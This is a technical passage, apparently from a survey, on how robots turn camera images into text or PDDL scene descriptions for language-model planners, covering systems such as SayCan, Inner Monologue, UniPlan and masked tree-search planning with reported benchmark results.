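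The language model also made errors when proposing objects. It proposed suitable objects for 92% of 25 instructions that implied an object without naming it, such as a knife for filleting fish, but for only 60% of 15 instructions that required it to break a category into items, such as the ingredients for a luxurious breakfast. If it doesn't propose eggs for the breakfast, the planner's text will omit them, even if the map records them perfectly.

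Absent objects were even harder to handle. When Chen and colleagues removed something the task required in one set of robot trials, the robot correctly recognised this and stopped 40% of the time. False detections caused 56% of the failures. In a separate test with correct object lists, the planner stopped in only 60% of such cases, so better detection would not have prevented every failure.

### A detector and pose pipeline on a robot

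NLMap's positions are good enough for driving to an object, but to grasp it, a robot usually needs its pose (its position and orientation). In *Hierarchical Prompting with Dual LLM Modules for Robotic Task and Motion Planning*, Źróbek, Pulli and colleagues (2026) used a detector called YOLOX to draw a box around each object and name it. A second network, GDR-Net, then estimated the pose from the part of the image inside the box. The software also had a 3D model of every object the detector could recognise, including its diameter, and people had marked the grasping points in advance.

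The planner, a Llama language model with 70 billion parameters, receives almost none of this information. When it queries the scene, it gets a list of object names such as "029_plate" and "011_banana". If the plan is to put the banana to the left of the plate, the names, poses and diameters go into a separate prompt for calculating the coordinates, which keeps the geometry out of the main prompt.

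Źróbek and colleagues tested the system in 24 scenarios and reported an overall success rate of 86%. It succeeded in 87.5% of 16 simple placements and 80% of five broader requests, such as preparing breakfast, and it recognised all three impossible tasks. A program simulated each pick and place without moving a real arm, and people judged the results, so the score measures planning and placement but does not account for failed grasps.

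Źróbek and colleagues also measured how much the chosen coordinates varied for each spatial relation. The variance was close to zero for "on top" and 0.02 m² for "right", but 0.76 m² for "behind", which corresponds to a spread of almost 0.9 m. Because the language model ran at temperature zero, a setting that removes most randomness from its output, they attribute the variation mainly to unstable boxes and poses. Builders of similar systems should be more careful with "behind" and "in front of" than with "left of", especially if the robot has only one view.

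Źróbek and colleagues tested only picking on a real Tiago robot, with a mustard bottle, an apple and a can of spam on a cluttered table. The system identified the target and planned correctly every time. The failures came from motion planning and from calibration, which means measuring where the camera sits relative to the robot. The can sometimes needed a manual correction, and in the apple trial the robot had a minor collision with another object. The researchers count these as execution failures, but a calibration error also makes the description wrong, because it shifts the coordinates of every object in a way that can't be detected from the text.

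### When two views disagree

A second camera can show what the first one misses, but the description made from its images can also conflict with the first camera's. Nguyen, Kayan and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability*, studied this using photographs of real blocks taken from the front and the side. Each problem shows a starting arrangement and a goal arrangement, and the system must find the moves from one to the other. Software checked the plans, and no robot carried them out.

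One set of 110 problems uses six blocks, arranged so that a single photo is ambiguous. A blue block might rest on the red block in front, for example, or on a purple block hidden behind it. Five other sets test larger and larger scenes, from six blocks to 100. Nguyen and colleagues gave the VLM three different roles:

- **Planner:** it receives all the photos and writes the moves.
- **Formalizer:** it combines the two photos of an arrangement into one formal description, and a conventional search program finds the moves.
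- **Perceiver:** it describes each photo separately as a list of stacks, from bottom to top. Ordinary software merges the lists, and the same search program finds the moves.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved with the VLM as planner / formalizer / perceiver. The Gemma and Qwen models have downloadable weights.

| Problem set | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.5-122B | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
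| Ambiguous depth | 1 / 0 / 97 | 0 / 0 / 95 | 73 / 71 / 100 |
| 6 blocks | 82 / 62 / 99 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 95 / 100 / 100 |
| 12 blocks | 56 / 20 / 86 | 45 / 50 / 51 | 81 / 95 / 100 |
| 20 blocks | 2 / 2 / 22 | 0 / 0 / 6 | 29 / 93 / 100 |
| 40 blocks | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 28 / 89 / 90 |
| 100 blocks | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 3 / 84 |

In the ambiguous set, the systems had to place 1,320 blocks. The two views agreed on 389 placements, only one view covered another 519, and the views disagreed on 412, or 31%. Every claim without a contradiction was correct, and in all 412 conflicts one of the two views was right. The VLMs therefore extracted the right answer for every block, and the difficulty was choosing between the two views when they disagreed.

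When Gemma and Qwen had to combine the views themselves, they chose correctly in 50 to 61% of conflicts, little better than chance. Gemini chose correctly in 91 to 93%, but its errors add up because each problem contains almost four conflicts on average. If the choices were independent, a model that was right 92% of the time would resolve every conflict in about 73% of problems, close to Gemini's actual success rates of 71 and 73%.

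The merging software chose correctly at least 99.8% of the time. It converts each description into claims, such as "blue on purple" or "nothing on red", and looks for the arrangement that satisfies the claims with the greatest total weight. A claim that two blocks touch has twice the weight of a claim that a space is empty. The software also identifies blocks whose neighbours are undisputed, meaning the descriptions together list at most one block directly above and one directly below. Any contact involving such a block gets a bonus larger than the weight of all the ordinary contact claims combined. In the example, none of the claims about the purple block conflict, so the software places the blue block on it. Without the bonus, success on the ambiguous set fell from 95–100% to 79–83%.

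Merging cannot restore what both descriptions leave out. With 100 blocks, 92% of the placements in Gemma's merged description were correct, but they covered only 10% of the scene, compared with 99% for Gemini's. Image size may partly explain Gemma's low coverage, since Nguyen and colleagues reduced every photo to 256 × 256 pixels and the VLM had to read a small number on each block. The VLM received a full list of the blocks in advance, which a household robot would rarely have.

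The main lesson for a builder is to keep the claims from each view separate until an explicit rule merges them. A VLM that writes one combined description resolves conflicts between the views without recording them. The exact rule is harder to transfer. Nguyen and colleagues designed the arrangements so that the two photos together determined the answer, which meant one view was always right. In a real kitchen, both views could be wrong, possibly in the same way.

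When the rule cannot settle a conflict, the description can include both candidates, as in "mug_2 on counter or in sink, views disagree". This is more useful than "mug_2 location unknown" because it gives the planner two places to check. It is also safer than picking one location, which might be wrong and would hide the disagreement from the planner. The text should still allow for "neither", since the mug may be somewhere else.

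### Writing "unknown" instead of guessing

A single view can also leave a fact open. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, let a VLM answer "true", "false" or "null" to questions such as whether a cabinet is open. They read the probability that the model assigns to each answer. If "null" is the most likely, the software sets the probability of the fact, *p*, to 0.5. Otherwise it calculates

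*p = p(true) / [p(true) + p(false)]*

It then combines *p* with the probability from earlier images, *β*, by adding their log-odds:

*log[β_new / (1 − β_new)] = log[β / (1 − β)] + log[p / (1 − p)]*

Two answers of 0.8 raise a starting probability of 0.5 to about 0.94. A "null" answer leaves the probability unchanged. But because the formula treats each image as new evidence, a robot that repeatedly captures the same misleading view can assign a high probability to something false.

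In one of Azran and colleagues' simulated tasks, a radio behind the gripper led the VLM to report that the robot was already holding a book. A system that accepts this answer sends the robot to the shelf without the book. Their system keeps both possibilities and looks for a plan that works in either case. It completed 86.7% of simple tasks, compared with 40.0% for a version that treated each answer as certain. The two versions also planned differently, so the "null" answer alone may not explain the gain.

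A language-model planner can use the same information in a simpler form. The software can write "clean" when the probability that an object is clean is above one threshold, "dirty" when it is below a lower one, and "unknown" in between, with stricter thresholds where a mistake would be serious.

Labeling something "unknown" is useful only if the system acts on the label. In *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models* (Tanaka, Stephenson and colleagues, 2026), the VLM decides whether to start planning, gather more evidence or stop. While gathering evidence, the robot may open doors or lift objects out of the way, but it may not start cooking. An object enters the formal description only after it appears in a camera image. In a simulated kitchen without a carrot, the system was able to search for one and then abandon a soup that required it. But the simulator detected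 every visible object without error, so the test did not include the kind of false detections that misled NLMap.

### Looking closely where the task requires it

*Dive into the Scene* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SceneDiver, a system that uses the task to decide where to look, because checking every object from every angle would take too long. SceneDiver first produces a rough scene graph of the image. A VLM reads the graph as text and writes a focus plan, a list of regions that may matter. It then examines each region in turn. It can accept an object, zoom in further, or search nearby if the object isn't where the graph puts it. Finally, the software dims and blurs the rest of the image, and the VLM chooses an action.

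In one assembly task, the robot was holding a green block and several others lay nearby. The graph could not show whether the robot had the right one. Close-up views showed that the block had the correct shape but needed turning, so the VLM added the stand used for turning blocks to the set of relevant regions.

Focusing raised success on 30 assembly scenes from 38.7% to 46.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 14.7% to 28.7% with a much smaller Qwen model. In a separate navigation test, giving the VLM the whole scene graph as extra text helped very little; with Gemini 2.5 Flash and simple instructions, it raised success from 68.0% to 68.7%, while the full focusing method reached 74.7%. These are older models, and newer ones may need less help.

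SceneDiver still makes its final decision from an image, so these results do not show how well a text-only planner would do. But the same procedure could produce a written description, using the close-up views to fill in fields such as "clean" or "dirty". It can also find objects missing from the list. When Xiao and colleagues deleted 10% to 50% of the objects from the graph, the close-up search recovered at least 96.8% of them. In the kitchen, a first pass might find only one mug on the counter, and a closer look around the milk could find the other.

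## Turning the description into executable steps

A language model can turn the description into a sequence of skills by writing the steps freely or by scoring each skill on a list. Alternatively, software can treat the description as a formal planning problem and search for a solution.

### Writing the plan freely

The simplest method is to put the instruction, the scene description and the list of skills in a prompt and ask for the steps. For the example kitchen, a language model might write:

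1. pick up milk_1
2. open fridge_1
3. put milk_1 in fridge_1
4. close fridge_1
5. pick up mug_1
6. hand mug_1 to user

This plan includes the right mug, but it fails at the second step because the robot's only gripper is holding the milk. A person with two hands could follow the steps in this order, which may be why a language model would write it.

Language-model planners often choose actions that the robot cannot carry out at that moment. Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, tested GPT-4o on the text version of ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The simulator described the scene in words, so there were no perception errors. GPT-4o completed 61.9% of 134 tasks when it chose each action freely. When software checked its choices, about 23% were impossible when it chose them.

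Writing the rules into the prompt doesn't reliably prevent this. In *UniPlan*, Ye, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a map of a real building, images of the relevant places and the rules for handling objects. It produced a correct plan for about 40% of 50 tasks in three of the four test settings. In the fourth, the doors were closed and the robot had only one arm, so it could not open a door while carrying something. Success there fell to 17.5%. GPT-5.2 is an older model and ran with its reasoning turned off, so a current model would probably do better.

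### Scoring a list of skills

A language model can also assign a probability to text that it did not write. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, used this to build SayCan, which chooses every step from a fixed list of skills. For each skill *a*, the software reads off the probability that the language model gives to its name as the next line of the plan. It then multiplies this by the chance that the robot would succeed at the skill now:

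*score(a) = p(a | g, h) · c(a, o)*

Here *p* is how useful the skill is, given the instruction *g* and the earlier steps *h*, and *c* is the chance that the skill succeeds, given the camera image *o*. The robot runs the skill with the highest score, adds it to the list of earlier steps and repeats the process until "done" scores highest. Ahn and colleagues multiply the two numbers because a skill makes progress only if it is the right one to choose and it succeeds.

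Suppose the robot is at the start of the kitchen task, with an empty gripper and a closed fridge. The numbers below are invented:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| put milk_1 in fridge_1 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| pick up milk_1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
| open fridge_1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| pick up mug_1 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 |

The language model alone would choose to put the milk in the fridge, which is impossible with an empty gripper. The product rules this out, but it favors picking up the milk before opening the fridge, because that step is possible and seems useful. The robot then cannot open the door while holding the milk, and has to set the carton down again. SayCan can get into such positions because it looks only one step ahead, although it can also get out of them if the right skill is on the list.

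The prompt for SayCan's language model contained only the instruction and the earlier steps, not a description of the scene, so the scene affected the choice only through *c*. For picking up objects, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning estimated *c* from the camera image, while for placing them, *c* depended on the state of the gripper.

This works only when the scene determines whether a skill is possible, not whether it is useful. A robot can grasp a dirty mug as easily as a clean one, so *c* is the same for both, and nothing in the language model's input indicates which mug is dirty. A builder can fix this by adding the description to that input, which changes the first factor to *p(a | g, d, h)*.

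Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan with 101 instructions in a mock office kitchen. Human judges accepted 84% of its plans, and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. When SayCan ignored each skill's chance of success, the judges accepted 67% of the plans. They accepted 74% when the language model wrote steps freely and software matched each one to the most similar skill, much as in the early GPT-3 tests in VirtualHome. Ignoring the chance of success reduced accuracy most on 11 instructions that tested awareness of the current state, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already have finished part of the job. The share of these planned correctly fell from 64% to 18%.

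On the longest tasks, most of SayCan's failures came from stopping too early, for example after bringing one object when the user had asked for two. SayCan has no separate test of whether the task is finished and stops when the language model ranks the word "done" highest.

### A formal planning problem

A formal planner avoids both problems by looking several steps ahead and checking the goal explicitly. The usual language for this is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which OntoPlan also uses. As *Simulation to Rules* (2025) explains, a PDDL problem has a domain file, which contains the rules that apply to every task, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal for one task.

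The domain file gives each action's preconditions, along with its effects, meaning the facts it changes. Putting an object into a container might look like this:

```
(:action put-in
  :parameters (?o - item ?c - container)
  :precondition (and (holding ?o) (is-open ?c) (reachable ?c))
  :effect (and (in ?o ?c) (gripper-empty)
               (not (holding ?o))))
```

Names that start with question marks are placeholders for objects. If *milk_1* and *fridge_1* fill them, then before the action starts, the robot must be holding the milk, and the fridge must be open and within reach. Afterwards, the milk is in the fridge and the gripper is empty.

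The main part of the problem file comes from the scene description and the instruction:

```
(:init (on-counter milk_1) (on-counter mug_1) (on-counter mug_2)
       (clean mug_1) (gripper-empty) (reachable fridge_1))
(:goal (and (in milk_1 fridge_1) (not (is-open fridge_1))
            (exists (?m - mug)
                    (and (clean ?m) (with-user ?m)))))
```

A search program, or solver, starts from these facts. If *s* is the current set of facts, an action is possible when all its preconditions are in *s*. The solver then removes the facts that the action makes false and adds those it makes true:

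*s′ = (s − removed facts) + added facts*

It repeats this for different sequences of actions until it finds one that reaches the goal. In the shortest plan here, the robot opens the fridge first, because picking up the milk first would add two steps, putting it down and picking it up again.

A plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the goal is true at the end. Validity depends only on the two files, not on the actual kitchen. If the problem file wrongly lists a dirty mug, mug_2, as clean, a plan that brings the user mug_2 is still valid.

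The file above does not state that mug_2 is dirty or that the fridge is closed, because ordinary PDDL treats any unlisted fact as false. It has no value for "unknown", so the software must resolve any unknown field before writing the file. Conditions are safer when a missing fact blocks the action. If the goal requires a "clean" mug and the perception module fails to list mug_1 as clean, the solver finds no plan, which at least alerts the builder. If the goal requires only that the mug is not "dirty" and the module fails to list mug_2 as dirty, the solver may choose the dirty mug without warning.

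### Writing the problem file from images

In *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a VLM can write the problem file from images. They supplied the domain file and used two models, GPT-5.2 and the open-weight Qwen3-VL-235B. There were three datasets:

| Dataset | Problems | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated blocks | 10 | One clean image of each scene |
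| Real blocks | 102, with 12-step plans on average | Four frames from a camera on a robot arm, some blurred or partly blocked |
| Simulated household tasks | 150 | Usually four to six partial views |

In the baseline, the VLM wrote the plan itself. In the other five methods, it wrote a problem file and a solver found the plan. The VLM wrote this file in one of the following ways:

- directly from the images
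- after writing a caption that listed the objects, their properties and their spatial relations
- after writing a scene graph, with an entry for every object and relation it found
- after marking each item on a full list of possible facts as true or false
- after answering a separate question about each possible fact

All five methods beat the baseline with both models on all three datasets. None of the problem files had syntax errors, so the remaining failures came from their contents. He and colleagues suggest that the baseline did badly because the models did not reason at length before answering, and a model that does might narrow the gap.

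Qwen, the weaker model, did better when it first wrote a caption or, to a lesser extent, a scene graph. GPT-5.2 did about as well or better when it wrote the file directly. Checking every possible fact, all at once or one at a time, didn't help either model.

The models left out true facts more often than they added false ones. With one method, 89% of the starting facts that GPT-5.2 listed were correct, but they covered only 80% of the facts in the reference file. Typically, when a block stood on the table with nothing on top of it, the VLM often listed only one of those two facts, though the solver needs both to move the block. For Qwen, relations between objects were still the main weakness, while GPT-5.2 listed starting facts about as accurately as goals.

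The format also affected which facts the model missed. In one example, the caption correctly described a stack of three blocks but got another stack wrong. The scene graph listed every block on the table but missed many facts about which blocks were on top of others. So two descriptions of the same image can lead to different plans, even when the same model writes both.

Writing a formal problem helps some models and hurts others. In Nguyen and colleagues' block tests, it lowered Gemma's scores with 6 and 12 blocks but greatly raised Gemini's with 20 and 40. A model that formalizes the scene no longer has to plan, but it must write every relevant fact correctly, and a weak model can lose more from mistakes in those facts than it gains from not having to plan.

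UniPlan reduces this burden by having the VLM write less. Ordinary code supplies the robot's position, the state of its hands, and the rooms and doors, all of which the software already has. The VLM adds only the objects, their states and the goal, using the instruction and images of the relevant places. Ye and colleagues took the basic action rules from a system that learns them from videos and used a program to add rules for driving, doors and a second arm.

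Using a formal language such as PDDL is not enough to ensure correct plans. UniPlan, which uses PDDL, produced correct plans for 84% of tasks on average. When the VLM also had to write out the map, this fell to about 65% without closed doors and 31% with them. DELTA, which also uses PDDL, solved only 19 to 27%, often because its problem files had no solution.

When Ye and colleagues replaced the images with a scene graph written in advance, success fell to 72.5%. The drop mostly shows the value of writing the description after the instruction is known, when the VLM can include details the task requires, such as whether a container is empty. It does not show whether planning from images works better than planning from text, because both versions planned from formal text.

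UniPlan's most common failure was again a missing or wrong fact about an object the VLM had correctly identified, which caused 7.5% of all runs to fail. Undetected objects and wrong relations between objects caused another 3.7% to fail. The tests assumed the robot would carry out every action perfectly.

### Using the rules as a check

A builder can also let the language model choose actions freely and check them against the PDDL rules, as Byrd and colleagues did in a system called SCLPlan. If the model proposes opening the fridge while the gripper is full, the software finds that a precondition is false and tries to add steps that make it true. Before each action, a solver also looks for a complete plan and takes over if it finds one.

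On ALFWorld, the check alone raised GPT-4o's success rate from 61.9% to 97.0%, and adding the solver raised it to 98.5%. Because the scene descriptions came from the simulator, these results show how much the rules help when perception is perfect.

The solver was much less useful on 16 harder tasks, such as "Cook an egg", for which the robot had no matching skill. GPT-4o had to work out that the robot could put the egg in a pan and turn on the stove. The solver found a complete plan at under 2% of the steps. Even so, the full system completed 15 of the 16 tasks, compared with 5 for GPT-4o alone. For requests that the builder cannot translate into a formal goal in advance, a language model with a rule checker is probably a better choice than a solver alone.

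### Restricting the model to possible actions

In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) apply the rules earlier, while the language model is still writing each action. Their system first explores the scene to collect facts, then plans from them without using any more images.

During exploration, a VLM receives the current camera image, the kinds of object the task requires, the facts so far and a list of places it can inspect. It proposes new facts and chooses where to look next. Separate software decides which facts to accept:

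- The effects of an action, such as an open fridge door, count only after the simulator reports that the action succeeded.
- The location of an object counts only if several viewpoints support it or if a physical test confirms it, such as briefly picking the object up and putting it back.
- A proposal without this support, or one that conflicts with other evidence, can prompt another look but does not become a fact.

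If the VLM reports a mug on the counter from a single view, the software can send the robot to check from another angle. The second view does not catch every error, since a VLM may misidentify an object from all angles. Exploration ends when the software has the facts it needs, the VLM signals a stop, or the robot runs out of steps. The result is a list of starting facts and a record of which real object each name refers to.

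A language model then writes the plan one token at a time, and a mask blocks every token that cannot lead to a possible action. In the example kitchen, the robot can at first open the fridge or pick up the milk or either mug. The first word can be "open" or "pick", but not "put" or "close". After "pick up", the model can write "milk_1" but not "fridge_1". The software sets the probability of every blocked token to zero and rescales the rest. When the action is complete, the software updates the facts to reflect its effects and computes a new mask.

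The mask keeps every step possible, but the plan can still go nowhere. The model could pick up mug_1, put it down and repeat this until it runs out of steps. The system therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations and spends more time on the promising ones. At each point, it chooses the permitted token *v* with the highest value of

*Q(v) + k · p(v) · √N / (1 + n(v))*

*Q(v)* is the value found so far for plans containing this token, and *p(v)* is the language model's probability for the token after masking. *N* is the number of visits to this point in the search, *n(v)* is the number of times the search has tried this token, and *k* controls how much the search explores. The second term favours tokens with a high *p(v)*, but it shrinks each time the search tries them. The search therefore tries unlikely tokens if the likely ones lead to poor plans.

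A plan that reaches the goal earns a fixed reward. Any other plan scores lower the longer it is and the further it ends from the goal, with that distance estimated by standard methods from planning software. If the language model ranks picking up the milk as the best first step, the search can still find that opening the fridge first leads to a shorter plan. The search has up to 250 seconds for each task.

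The mask guarantees that the rules allow every action in a finished plan, because each action must be possible given the starting facts and the changes the rules predict from earlier actions. This guarantee holds in the simulator only if the rules correctly describe how actions work and each name refers to the right object. If the fridge has a child lock that is missing from the rules, the plan may fail at the first step. If the software has swapped the two mugs' names, every action may succeed and the user will still get the dirty one. The mask also does not guarantee reaching the goal, since the search can run out of time.

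### How much the written description contributes

Albinhassan and colleagues tested the system on 200 VirtualHome tasks and 134 ALFWorld tasks, using Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with each model, from smallest to largest. For a given model size, all the text-based planners started from the same facts.

| Planner | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
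|---|---|---|
| Direct visual planner | 5.5 / 10.0 / 62.5 | 1.5 / 6.0 / 26.9 |
| Text, free plan | 66.0 / 59.0 / 61.0 | 2.4 / 10.0 / 15.4 |
| Text with mask | 84.0 / 99.5 / 98.5 | 24.0 / 31.5 / 32.3 |
| Text with search | 78.0 / 93.0 / 99.0 | 4.8 / 22.3 / 29.2 |
| Text with mask and search | 94.5 / 99.5 / 99.0 | 90.3 / 97.8 / 95.5 |

The full system succeeded in 94.5 to 99.5% of VirtualHome tasks and 90.3 to 97.8% of ALFWorld tasks. With the smallest model, it beat the largest direct visual planner by 32.0 percentage points on VirtualHome and 63.4 on ALFWorld. The mask alone was almost enough for the two larger models on VirtualHome. ALFWorld required both the mask and the search, probably because its plans are longer and involve more objects and containers.

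This lead does not show that text is a better input than images. With the largest model, the free text planner did no better than the direct visual planner on VirtualHome and did worse on ALFWorld. Letting the model reason at length before writing the plan barely changed these results, with scores of 59.0% on VirtualHome and 16.9% on ALFWorld. The written facts raised the smallest model's success on VirtualHome from 5.5% to 66.0%, but it still failed almost every ALFWorld task.

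Even these comparisons are not entirely fair, because the text planners wrote the whole plan without feedback, while the direct visual planner received a new image and a success or failure message after every action. The text planners would probably have done better with feedback.

Most of the largest model's gain came from the mask and the search, which both depend on a ready-made model of the actions. Even the search without a mask used the action model to score its plans. The direct visual planner worked without the action model. It could not use the mask in its existing form, because the software has to compare preconditions with a list of facts, which an image does not provide. In this system, the written description helps mainly by making formal tools usable.

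The system also received its goal in formal terms, while the direct visual planner had to interpret a sentence. Systems that use PDDL differ in how much of this work they leave to the language model:

| System | Action rules | Starting facts | Goal | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Supplied | VLM | VLM | Solver |
| Ye and colleagues | Learned from video, then extended by code | VLM for objects, code for the robot and map | VLM | Solver |
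| Byrd and colleagues, on ALFWorld | Written by an engineer | Simulator's text | Language model | Language model with checks, or solver |
| Albinhassan and colleagues | Supplied | VLM with evidence rules | Code, from the benchmark's annotation | Language model with mask and search |

The formal goal may not have helped much in these tests, since the instructions were simple and the direct visual planner's prompt also named the objects exactly. It would matter more in a home, where a language model turning "put the milk away" into a formal goal has to infer that the milk belongs in the fridge and that the door should end up closed. Albinhassan and colleagues' tests also largely avoid the matching errors that caused most of OntoPlan's failures.

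A stronger VLM also reduced the gap. Gemini 3 Flash, used as a direct visual planner, completed 91.0% of VirtualHome tasks and 50.8% of ALFWorld tasks. In repeated runs with more reasoning, it averaged 87.2% on VirtualHome and 55.0% on ALFWorld. Its VirtualHome result was not significantly different from that of the full system with the smallest Qwen model. Newer VLMs may do better on ALFWorld.

The full system's remaining failures came mostly from exploration. Averaged over the three model sizes, 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks failed because a fact was missing or wrong. Some of these failures involved small objects that were hard to see, such as a fork that blended into a tabletop. In others, the robot searched many plausible places but ran out of steps before finding the object. Only 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks failed after the system had collected usable facts, and all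 of those failures occurred with the smallest model.

The direct visual planners failed differently. On ALFWorld, the largest Qwen model got stuck in a loop in 42.5% of tasks, either repeating the same action at least five times or alternating between two. The full system cannot loop this way while carrying out a plan, but because it is an open-loop planner, it cannot recover from a failed step.

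## Keeping the description current while the robot acts

A description can be correct when the planner reads it and wrong a few seconds later. In the example kitchen, the milk may slip out of the gripper while the text still reads "milk_1 in gripper", or someone may close the fridge just after the robot has opened it. If the robot turns towards the user and the mugs leave the camera's view, the software can no longer check where they are, though the text may still be correct.

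### The update loop

To keep up with such changes, the software can treat the description as a record and revise it after every skill:

1. Predict what the skill should change. Opening the fridge should turn "fridge_1 closed" into "fridge_1 open" and leave everything else as it was.
2. Run the skill, take a new image and describe it.
3. Compare the new description with the prediction, field by field.
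4. Correct the record where they differ.
5. If the differences do not affect the plan, continue. Otherwise, retry the step or ask the planner for a new plan.
6. Stop when the record meets every goal condition, or when the robot has used up its retries.

If the builder has already written each skill's effects in PDDL, the same rules can supply the predictions. For each fact *f*, the new record *r′* is then

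*r′(f) = the observed value, if the camera can see f*

*r′(f) = the predicted value, if it cannot*

| Prediction | New image | Corrected record | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| milk_1 in gripper | Milk on the counter, gripper empty | milk_1 on counter, gripper empty | Retry the grasp |
| fridge_1 open | Fridge closed, milk in gripper | fridge_1 closed | Replan: put the milk down and open the fridge again |
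| milk_1 in fridge_1 | Closed fridge door | milk_1 in fridge_1, last seen at turn 5 | Continue |
| mug_1 on counter | Empty spot where the mug stood | mug_1 location unknown | Search or ask |

Simple software can confuse an object that is out of view with one that is gone. Milk hidden behind a door won't appear in the image, but it should stay in the description. If a mug is missing and the camera has a clear view of its spot, someone has probably moved it. To tell these cases apart, the software must track which parts of the room the image covers as well as which objects are in it.

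A predicted value can be wrong if the skill it depends on fails. If the arm blocks the camera while the robot puts the milk on the shelf, the software should get another camera view before it records the milk as put away. Storing when the camera last saw each object also helps, because in a busy kitchen a ten-minute-old sighting of a mug is weak evidence of where the mug is now.

### Feedback as text: Inner Monologue

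In *Inner Monologue*, Huang and colleagues built an early version of this loop by adding written feedback to the planner's prompt after each step. They tested three kinds:

- Success detection reports whether the last skill worked, for example "success: no".
- Passive scene description arrives at every step without a request. It may list the visible objects or the parts of the task that the robot has finished.
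- Active scene description answers a question from the planner, such as what is in a drawer. A person or another model could answer, but in these experiments only people did.

The first experiment used a simulated arm with blocks and bowls. The planner was a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, small by current standards. Huang and colleagues added random errors to the camera images and the arm's movements so that steps would sometimes fail. The feedback was an oracle description, taken from the simulator's true state.

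One version of the system received only a list of objects, and another also received success reports. In a third, the language model first wrote a list of subgoals, such as "cyan block is on the top left corner", and after each move the software listed the ones that were currently true. The comparison was CLIPort, a network trained to carry out whole instructions from images. CLIPort could not detect when to stop, so the simulator signaled when to stop. The table gives success rates in percent over 50 runs per task.

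| Task | CLIPort with stop signal | Object list | List and success reports | List and finished subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 74 | 80 | 90 | 94 |
| Stack all blocks | 32 | 4 | 10 | 26 |
| All blocks in one corner or on one side | 32 | 30 | 28 | 30 |
| All blocks in one bowl | 94 | 52 | 46 | 56 |
| Blocks in different corners | 0 | 20 | 20 | 26 |
| Blocks in matching bowls | 0 | 56 | 70 | 82 |
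| Blocks in mismatched bowls | 0 | 62 | 76 | 86 |
| Stack all blocks in one corner or on one side | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The average success rate over the eight tasks rose from 38% with the object list to 43% with success reports and 51% with a list of finished subgoals. The subgoal list probably helped more because it covers the whole task. A success report covers only the last move, so it is still "success" if the third block lands correctly but knocks the first two off the tower. CLIPort did as well or better on three of the four tasks it had trained on, and failed completely on the four it had not.

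The second experiment used a real arm and an open-vocabulary detector, with ten runs on each of two tasks. In the stacking task, two of the three blocks already formed a tower, and the upper one hid the lower one from the camera, so a planner that read an object list only at the start had no information about the hidden block. The other task was to sort fruit and bottles from a cluttered plate.

With only the initial list, the robot succeeded in 20% of runs. Updating the list after each step raised this to 45%, success reports alone to 40%, and both together to 90%. An updated list reveals objects that were hidden, while a success report prompts the planner to repeat a failed grasp. The software also kept a list of objects seen earlier or already sorted, so that the planner would stop at the right time.

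The success detector on the real arm was crude. It compared the centre of the detected object with the intended position, and for stacking it accepted a difference of up to 3 cm, although the blocks were only 4 cm wide. A stricter limit would have rejected good placements, because the detector often misjudged an object's centre. Accepting a bad placement is usually worse than retrying a good one unnecessarily, because the planner then continues with a false fact in the record.

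In the third experiment, a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen, and SayCan served as the baseline. The success detector consisted of two trained networks. One used images from before and after a skill to estimate how likely it was that the skill had worked. The other used the same images to predict which skill the robot had performed. The software reported success only if the first network's estimate was high and the second network's prediction matched the right skill, which reduced the number of false reports of success.

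Over 120 runs, SayCan completed 30.8% of tasks, the version with success reports 48.7%, and the version that also received object lists 60.4%. The difference was largest when people deliberately made skills fail. With these failures, in tasks that combined driving and handling objects, SayCan completed none, the version with success reports 25%, and the version with object lists as well 75%. Because the runs were divided among three systems and six test conditions, each rate for a single condition is based on only about seven runs.

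A person wrote the object lists for the kitchen experiments, so the results show what the planner could do with very good perception. Huang and colleagues also tested two detectors on ten kitchen runs. ViLD found 72% of the objects, and 86% of its detections were correct. MDETR found 88%, but only 40% of its detections were correct. Even when the feedback was good, the planner sometimes ignored it and chose objects that were not in the scene.

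For active questions, the language model chose after each step whether to continue or ask a question. The example prompts include questions about whether the robot had picked up a thin snack and which drink the user would prefer. Huang and colleagues present this as a case study without success rates. A current VLM could answer the question about the snack, but only the user can answer the one about the drink.

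### Replanning when new objects appear

In the Inner Monologue experiments, the planner received feedback after every skill. *LLM-Planner* (Song, Sadler and colleagues, 2022) calls the language model less often. It generates a full plan and adds objects to a list as its detector finds them. It replans only if a step fails or takes too long. The prompt for the new plan contains the instruction, the finished steps and the current object list.

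For example, a robot searching for a potato may not find one but see a fridge along the way. The next prompt includes the fridge in its object list. The language model has learned that people keep food in fridges, so it adds a step to look inside.

Song and colleagues tested this on ALFRED with GPT-3. From 100 pairs of instructions and plans, the software picked the nine most similar to the new task and put them in the prompt. The researchers kept the perception and movement software of an existing system, HLSM, and replaced only its planner. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in unfamiliar rooms. Some tests gave only the goal, while others added step-by-step instructions in English.

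| Planner | Example plans | Goal only | With step-by-step instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLSM's own | 21,023 | 20.3 | Not reported |
| HLSM's own | 100 | Not reported | 0.6 |
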